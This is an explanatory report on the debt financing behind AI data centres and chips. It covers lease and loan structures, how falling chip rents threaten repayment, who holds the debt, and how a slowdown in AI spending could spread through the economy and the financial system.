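Anthropic told investors that computing bought under short-term deals costs it significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. It spent $5 billion on such deals in the third quarter and blamed them for most of its operating loss. Customers pay extra for immediate supply when there is a shortage, whereas computing would be getting cheap if companies had built too many data centres. In the telecom bust, for example, carriers were cutting prices while most of their fibre lay unused.

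Demand has also repeatedly exceeded forecasts. In November 2026 Gartner said that users' needs had grown faster than expected, and forecast that spending on AI infrastructure would rise by 53 per cent to $2.4 trillion in 2027. Its definition of AI infrastructure is broader than data-centre owners' capital expenditure. Carpinelli and colleagues note that AI services reached a billion users within about three years, while the internet took about 15. They add that building too little is also risky. A developer that runs short of computing has to ration its service, use weaker models or raise prices, and may lose customers to a competitor.

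In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion, and Google promised the lenders some protection if the company renting the buildings stops paying.

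The chip loans come in three parts, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of them.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0bn | 1 point above US government bonds | Broadcom, and repayment before B |
| A2 | $24.0bn | 5.75% | Broadcom, and repayment before B |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | Anthropic's lease and the chips alone |

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back AI computing soon, and the evidence for this is good. The same evidence gives less support to the claim that AI revenue can repay the loans, because investors accepted only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion, or 9 per cent, without a guarantee from Broadcom or Google. Still, those investors have done well so far. Repaying the $34.5 billion in equal yearly amounts at about 6 per cent would take $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's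 revenue when the company announced the plan, but only about an eighth of it by the third quarter of 2026. The lease also lasts as long as repayment is likely to take, so repayment does not depend on finding a second customer for old chips.

Wachter and Wachter take another approach and work out what the hyperscalers must believe. They assume that managers do not knowingly invest at a loss. If AI equipment lasts four years, a company has to replace a quarter of it each year to stand still, so the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 implies that they owned about $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they are likely to spend $2,452 billion. Part of that replaces old equipment, and the rest makes sense only if the amount of equipment worth owning has multiplied by b:

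b = (2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

In Wachter and Wachter's model, this happens when AI businesses become 2.7 times as productive. Without another jump, the American economy grows about 5 percentage points more by 2030. They also consider one or two more jumps of the same size, with a 50 per cent chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030. With two more jumps, the extra growth is 58 percentage points and AI makes up 39 per cent of the economy.

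The investment shows what managers expect, but Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as they were in the fibre boom. They also note that companies racing for the same market may together build too much. Their calculation for individual companies suggests that the danger is greatest at Oracle, whose spending makes sense only if productivity has risen sixfold, while Amazon's requires a doubling. Oracle also has the weakest credit rating of the five.

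Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that profits support the prices of the largest infrastructure companies, while speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits look more like a bubble. A lender therefore needs to know which company owes the money as well as whether AI will succeed.

### Cheaper models and falling rents

AI could become much more useful while the companies that borrowed to supply it earn less. Competitors may release cheaper models, or researchers may find ways to answer a question with less computing. If the price of an answer halves, customers have to buy twice as many for revenue to stay the same. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million, but extra use brought in about ten times as much, so revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Telecom carriers fared worse, because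 traffic doubled each year while bandwidth prices fell by 70 per cent.

Lower model prices affect lenders by reducing the rent on chips. An AI developer that earns less from each hour of computing will pay less for it when its contract ends. New chips also reduce the rent on older ones, since customers won't pay the old rent for a chip that does a third of the work. Suppose the campus rents out every chip at $3.00 an hour in its first year, and its owners owe lenders $1.6 billion a year for five years. The table gives the debt service coverage ratio, where anything below 1 means that income doesn't cover the debt payments.

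| Year | Rent stays the same | Rent falls 15% a year | Rent falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

All the chips are in use throughout, so a lender who looked only at chip use would see no problem. If the rent falls by 15 per cent a year, the campus still earns slightly more over five years than it owes, but the owners can make the payments in years 4 and 5 only if they saved the earlier surplus. If the rent falls by 30 per cent a year, the campus earns about $6 billion over the five years and owes $8 billion.

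A five-year contract at a fixed rent protects the lenders from a fall in rents by moving the loss to the tenant. The tenant then pays $3.00 an hour while new competitors pay perhaps half as much, and it may have to sell its own services for less than the rent. Microsoft could absorb that loss, but a developer with no other business may be unable to pay, leaving the lenders to find another customer after rents have fallen.

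### Growth that arrives after the debt is due

Revenue can also reach the level lenders hoped for, but too late. Suppose the campus earns $0.8 billion after running costs in its first year, and its earnings then rise by $0.4 billion a year to $2.4 billion in the fifth. Over the five years it earns $8 billion, almost exactly what it owes. But it falls $0.8 billion short of its debt payments in the first year and $0.4 billion short in the second, so the owners default unless they have savings or can borrow another $1.2 billion.

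Railways and unused fibre remained usable until demand arrived, but if lenders extend a chip loan from five years to eight, the chips may be worth little by then. The new customers will rent newer chips, and the income will go to the lenders who financed those. Loans for buildings and power connections are easier to extend because the next generation of chips will need them too, but these loans account for only about 15 per cent of the yearly payment.

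BIS economists found that private credit loans to AI companies have an average life of 4.7 years. A typical loan made at the end of 2026 will therefore fall due in the second half of 2031, more than a year before Gartner's earliest date for a 12 per cent return. Some borrowers will be earning enough by then to refinance, but others will have to persuade lenders that profits are coming soon and that five-year-old chips are acceptable collateral.

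## How a fall in AI spending would spread through the economy

If AI earns less than its lenders expect, or earns enough too late, the first losses will fall on the owners of particular data centres and on the funds that lent to them. The rest of the economy would suffer if other lenders lost money at the same time and became cautious. It would also suffer if hyperscalers cut their orders for buildings, chips and power equipment, even if every borrower kept repaying its loans.

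### Many loans, few tenants

Lenders usually reduce risk by spreading their money over many borrowers. Suppose three data centres have three unrelated tenants, each with a 5 per cent chance of getting into trouble. The chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. If the same company rents all three data centres, the chance is 1 in 20. Because three separate vehicles still issue the bonds, an investor who counts borrowers instead of tenants will think the portfolio is much safer than it is.

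When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, a sign that it might lower the rating, it did the same for Beignet and Sopaipilla, the vehicles that had borrowed for Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Neither vehicle had missed a payment. Schmedders uses the case to argue that a change in one customer's fortunes can reduce the value of investments in separate projects.

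Bondholders can lose money long before anyone defaults. A 20-year bond that pays 6 per cent a year sells for its full price of 100 when investors want a 6 per cent return. If bad news makes them want 6.5 per cent, the price falls to about 94.5. An insurer with $100 million in each of Meta's own bonds, the Louisiana bonds and the Texas bonds would have lost about $16.5 million on paper. The insurer could hold the bonds until they are repaid, but a fund that had borrowed four-fifths of the purchase price would have lost more than a quarter of its own money, and its lenders might ask for more collateral.

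A tenant could cause similar losses by scaling back its plans. If Microsoft announced that it would rent half as many new data centres next year, it would still pay rent on the ones it already leases. But developers who had bought land in the hope of a lease would struggle to borrow, and investors would doubt that Microsoft would renew its current leases.

Different tenants may depend on income from the same customer. OpenAI has agreed to buy computing from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, so an investor with loans to data centres for all four is exposed to OpenAI through each loan. Investment was spread across more companies in the 1990s technology boom. Aldasoro and colleagues found that companies which used computers and software did almost all the investing then, whereas the companies that produce the technology are driving the present boom. The present boom can therefore end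 if a few boards of directors decide to cut spending.

Investors can also sell their AI debt, as PIMCO did with half of its Hyperion bonds. Its funds bought $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre in April 2026 and had sold about half of it by late October. The sales protected PIMCO's clients when heavy new borrowing later pushed prices down, but other investors now hold those bonds and bear the risk.

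### Who holds the debt and who could have to sell

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report. Lichtenberg writes that the figure covers big technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electricity utilities, so strong companies probably owe much of it. If a tenth of it defaulted and banks recovered 52 cents on the dollar, as they did on bad loans in 2002, they would lose about $48 billion. All American banks together earned about $270 billion in 2024.

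The Fed found that other investors held the riskier debt, mainly high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private funds. Each would react differently to losses.

| Holder | Its position | What losses could make it do |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks | exposure of close to $1 trillion in the US | lend less, to protect their capital |
| High-yield bond funds | investors can withdraw at short notice | sell bonds to repay them |
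| Private credit funds open to withdrawals | loans are hard to sell | limit withdrawals and make fewer loans |
| Closed private credit funds | investors are locked in for about four to eight years | little at first, but new funds may not find investors |
| Life insurers | long-term promises to customers, high leverage | mostly wait, but sell if downgrades raise the capital they need |
| Pension funds | long-term promises, many shares | mostly wait, but sell if their derivatives require cash |
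| Hedge funds | very high leverage | sell quickly when lenders want more collateral |
| Owners of share index funds | large stakes in a few technology companies | nothing, though they may spend less |

Hedge funds are the most likely to start a fire sale. Their leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013, and a few funds accounted for most of it, according to 樊. They used it to trade government bonds and interest-rate contracts as well as shares, so losses on AI shares could lead them to sell assets unrelated to AI. Pension funds can also need cash suddenly. In September 2022 British pension funds had to sell government bonds to meet demands for collateral on their derivatives, and the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the fall in prices.

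Private credit funds are under less pressure to sell. Many business development companies let investors withdraw no more than about 5 per cent of the fund each quarter. If investors ask for 15 per cent, each gets a third of what they requested. The fund avoids selling loans at a bad price, but it can't lend out the cash it pays to investors. A data-centre developer whose loan falls due may then have to find another lender. Investors who expect a limit may also ask for more than they need. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) found that some American funds with large loans to software and AI companies had faced withdrawal requests that often reached the funds' limits. The Fed nevertheless considered the overall danger from further withdrawals limited, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

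Ordinary savers hold some of this debt without knowing it. In August 2026 a Fidelity mutual fund owned CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, or more than 1.6 per cent of its portfolio. If CoreWeave defaulted and its bonds fell to 17 cents on the dollar, as telecom bonds did in 2002, the fund would lose about 1.3 per cent of its value, a loss that savers might see in a bad month.

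Euro-area investors are also directly exposed to AI because the hyperscalers now sell bonds in euros, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). Fed governor Michael Barr says the deals are so complex that "it is hard to know where risk resides". In a sell-off, investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans may withdraw from all of them.

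### Fewer orders and less growth

Economic growth depends on the change in spending, so AI investment would stop adding to growth as soon as it levelled off. Analysts expected hyperscalers to spend $690 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. The table shows how much different outcomes would contribute to American growth in 2027. In the last column, half of any change in spending is on imports, such as chips made in Taiwan.

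| Spending in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Effect on US growth if all the money stays in the country | If half goes abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,090bn, as forecast | +$400bn | +1.3 points | +0.6 points |
| $690bn, no change | none | none | none |
| $480bn, a 30% fall | –$210bn | –0.7 points | –0.3 points |

If spending stayed at $690 billion, growth would be 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points lower than if the forecast came true, even though no company had cut its spending. A fall of 30 per cent would at most double that shortfall, and would still leave spending far above its 2025 level of about $380 billion.

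AI was already important to growth when spending was smaller. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated that data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth in the three years after 2022, though they noted that this may be too high because some of the equipment was imported. All investment in information technology, including ordinary software and office computers, accounted for almost half of growth in the quarters before their January 2026 study. The Fed called AI investment an important source of growth in 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a Hong Kong article on the Fed's report.

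A cut in AI spending would probably affect construction workers first. Meta expected its Hyperion data center to employ 5,000 construction workers at its peak and about 500 permanent staff, so most of the jobs last only while companies keep starting new sites. Chipmakers and the makers of transformers and cooling equipment would lose orders next. Much of that loss would fall on Asia, where chip exports have lifted growth, notably in South Korea.

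Electricity customers could lose money as well. Entergy, the local utility, is building three gas power stations to supply Hyperion, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but a gas power station can run for 30 or more. If Meta left and no other large customer came, regulators would have to decide how to divide the remaining cost between Entergy's shareholders and households.

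Falling share prices would reduce spending too. Schmedders reports that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November 2026, before a rally at the end of the month. If Americans owned all those shares and cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, output would fall by about $126 billion, or 0.4 per cent. The true effect is likely to be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and the richest tenth of American households, who can usually keep spending after a bad year, own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by households.

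Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in October 2025 that a stock-market crash like the one after 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and take about 2 percentage points off economic growth. Foreign investors would lose about $15 trillion more. If American households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, their spending would fall by $600 billion, or 1.9 per cent of output, which is close to Gopinath's estimate.

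### Growth after earlier booms

Aldasoro and colleagues compared six investment booms: Japanese business investment in the 1980s, Australian mining and Canadian oil in the 2000s, American oil in the 1970s and from 2003, and American technology in the 1990s. Economic growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. The slowdown was largest after the American technology boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. The researchers also found little evidence that growth was higher in the five years after a boom, even when the boom had produced useful technology.

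Six cases are too few to give a precise forecast. Part of the slowdown also arises because the year after a boom is compared with growth that the boom had raised. Other events may also have slowed growth. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to nearly 20 per cent by 1981, and the Japanese boom ended along with a collapse in property prices. Still, the result is consistent with a simple calculation for AI spending. Going from the forecast increase to a 30 per cent cut would take 1 to 2 percentage points off American growth, before counting any effect from share prices or lenders.

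American growth has recently been around 2 per cent a year, so losing 1 percentage point would mean a weak year and losing 2 would probably mean a recession. In January 2026, before most of the year's borrowing, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, but warned that the damage could be worse than in earlier booms if share prices fell sharply at the same time.

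### What the official assessments measured

Central banks and the IMF have asked different questions about AI, so their answers are hard to compare directly.

| Institution and date | What it examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | a moderate fall in AI share prices, with tighter lending | world growth 0.4 points lower |
| BIS economists, January 2026 | growth after six earlier booms | more than 1 point lower on average |
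| ECB, May 2026 | a severe shock to private credit | euro-area insurers lose over €300bn |
| ECB, November 2026 | risks to euro-area stability, including AI debt | banks not materially exposed, but linked to funds that are |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | debt, guarantees and bank exposure | banks sound, complex financing a weakness |

The ECB's May test is the most detailed. *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a severe shock in three stages. The first is direct losses on private loans, the second is losses on other risky loans to software companies, and the third is a general fall in market prices (Insurance Journal, *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says*, 2026). Euro-area insurers had €211 billion in private credit, banks €62.5 billion and pension funds €52 billion.

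FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says* reports that insurers lost more than €300 billion in the simulation and pension funds lost more than 5 per cent of their assets. The insurers lost more than they had invested in private credit. The pension funds had €52 billion in private credit, or 1.4 per cent of their assets, and lost more than three times that amount. Most of the losses must therefore have come from the shares and bonds whose prices fell in the later stages. A bank or insurer that checks only its direct loans to AI companies could badly underestimate its risk.

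The test also modelled nearly the opposite of an AI bust, with the worst shock falling on software companies, whose lenders worried in early 2026 that AI would make their products obsolete. Private credit funds therefore lose on some software loans if AI succeeds quickly, and on their data-centre loans if it disappoints. This partly hedges funds that lent to both software companies and data centres, but not those that lent mainly to one. The ECB added that lending to AI companies was growing fast and could become a bigger danger to European lenders if AI earned less than expected, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*.

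The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026) covers AI itself in more detail. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reports that trouble raising money or competition from cheaper models could undermine the earnings forecasts behind AI share prices, and that losses could spread from shares to bonds. The Bank of England's financial policy committee warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. In December 2025 the Bank began a joint exercise with banks and private funds to see how their reactions to a downturn would affect one another, which tests of single companies cannot show.

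The best-known American figure comes from the New York Fed's autumn survey, in which 87 per cent of market contacts named AI as a risk. Respondents were choosing the shocks that seemed most important over the next 12 to 18 months, not estimating how likely an AI bust was. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that their worries about AI included cyberattacks as well as complex financing and disappointing earnings. In a separate category, 52 per cent named a general fall in the prices of risky assets. The survey ended before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. His resignation added to the uncertainty about a company that guarantees other firms' debts.

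### How much the system could absorb

Barr, who described the $3 trillion of obligations outside the companies' balance sheets, said direct losses worried him less because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. According to EconoTimes, he also said that by November 2026 the large cloud companies had not yet spent or borrowed as much in total as telecom companies did in the investment cycle that began in 1995.

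The rest of the American economy also entered the autumn with moderate debts. 樊 reports that household debt was below its long-run median relative to GDP, and that most homeowners owned a large share of their homes outright. This matters because the evidence on housing bubbles shows that past slumps were deepest when households had borrowed heavily. Banks' capital was close to record levels, and the Fed stress-tests the largest banks each year by estimating their losses in a severe recession. Most private credit funds can hold their loans to maturity because their investors cannot withdraw early, and AI made up only about 5 per cent of the average fund's lending.

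The hyperscalers could protect lenders. If a neocloud or a developer failed, the hyperscaler that had guaranteed its lease would pay, and the loss would fall on shareholders who can afford it. The Fed recognised this benefit, but the guarantees also mean that hyperscalers could lose far more than their recorded debts suggest. Hyperscalers and chipmakers have also invested more than $100 billion in shares of AI developers and young cloud companies. Barr called this a small part of the suppliers' finances but essential to the companies that received it. A hyperscaler that wanted to save cash could stop investing at once, and its customers would then have to replace the money.

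Most of these protections work against slow losses. A share crash could force hedge funds to sell within days, and banks would then have to judge quickly which of their trading partners were safe. Fed vice chair Michelle Bowman said on 10 November that complex AI financing makes that judgment harder, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Leverage at the largest life insurers was in the top quarter of its historical range. Banks also had large unreported losses on bonds they had bought before interest rates rose.

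A quick banking crisis seems unlikely. A period of weak growth, with scarce credit for riskier companies, seems more plausible. The main uncertainty is whether large investors would sell at the same time, which can't be predicted from Fed data on total debt. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that Fed staff had started to model several scenarios for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment.

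### What central banks and governments could do

Central banks usually respond to a slump first by cutting interest rates. Lower rates would help households and ordinary companies more than data centres, whose costs depend more on how long their chips last than on interest rates.

Rate cuts may also be harder to make than they were in 2001, because by November 2026 the main central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, from May 2026, explains that higher rates raise costs for households, governments and indebted companies and lower the value of the bonds lenders own. But an AI slump would lower inflation by reducing demand for electricity, equipment and building workers. Central banks would then have more room to cut, though they might wait for several months of data first.

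A central bank can also lend to particular markets. In March 2020 the Fed promised to buy corporate bonds, and the promise alone brought private buyers back. The Fed set a limit of $750 billion in April but eventually bought only about $14 billion. A similar offer would suit the hyperscalers' bonds, which trade often and have high ratings. Designing one for private loans to neoclouds would be much harder, because those loans seldom trade and a central bank would have to decide what old chips are worth. The Fed also needs the Treasury's approval for such emergency lending, and it is not allowed to lend to insolvent companies.

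Governments have less room to increase spending than in 2001, when the United States had just run a budget surplus. In 2025 it had a deficit of about 6 per cent of GDP and a public debt roughly as large as the economy. If it borrowed heavily to fight a slump, bond investors might demand higher interest, which would raise borrowing costs for other borrowers. According to the ECB, weak growth and high energy prices could also leave European governments with little room to respond. Ordinary tax and benefit rules would still soften a recession, because people who lose their jobs pay less tax and receive more support.

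A cheaper step would be for regulators to require companies to publish the most they could owe under each guarantee, and funds to report which tenant backs each vehicle whose debt they own. In its May review the ECB asked for better data, more sharing of information between countries and stress tests that cover banks and funds together. It also wanted stronger powers over funds that borrow heavily or promise quick withdrawals. Disclosure during a panic can also help if the news is better than people feared. In May 2009 the Fed published stress test results showing that 10 of the 19 largest American banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Investors had feared much worse, and the banks were soon able to sell new shares. But new disclosure rules take time to write, and companies have already made most of the promises that would matter in the next few years.

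### The dispute over federal support

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the American government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, meaning guarantee some of the loans. After strong criticism, Friar said the word had made her point unclear, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout, and that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place.

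In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and suppliers of grid equipment. If the full cost of an $8.2 billion campus qualified, the credit would be worth about $2.9 billion. A loan guarantee that cut the interest rate from 10 to 5 per cent would save about $0.3 billion a year, and the government would pay nothing unless the borrower defaulted. Guarantees therefore look cheap in the budget, even though taxpayers would owe the most when the economy was weakest.

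The government already supports some of the power supply. In 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy, and guaranteed $1.6 billion of debt for transmission lines. This support is easier to defend than loans for chips, because other customers could use a power line for decades if an AI company left. A lender that seized five-year-old chips in a slump might get very little for them.

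Supporters of wider government help argue that the country gains more from AI than investors can capture, and that falling behind China would endanger its security. Critics answer that lenders would take more risk if taxpayers covered the losses, and that hyperscalers can afford their own guarantees. Sacks's argument about failing companies is weaker than it was in 2025, because the companies are now more closely tied together. OpenAI's failure, for example, would cause heavy losses at both Nvidia and Oracle.

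A promise not to rescue anyone may also fail to convince lenders. Before 2008 the American government did not formally guarantee the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies that financed mortgages. But investors expected a rescue and lent to them at low interest rates, and the Treasury eventually provided about $190 billion. If lenders think the same way about the largest AI companies, they will charge too little for the risk. Letting one of those companies fail would then cause a worse panic than if nobody had expected help.
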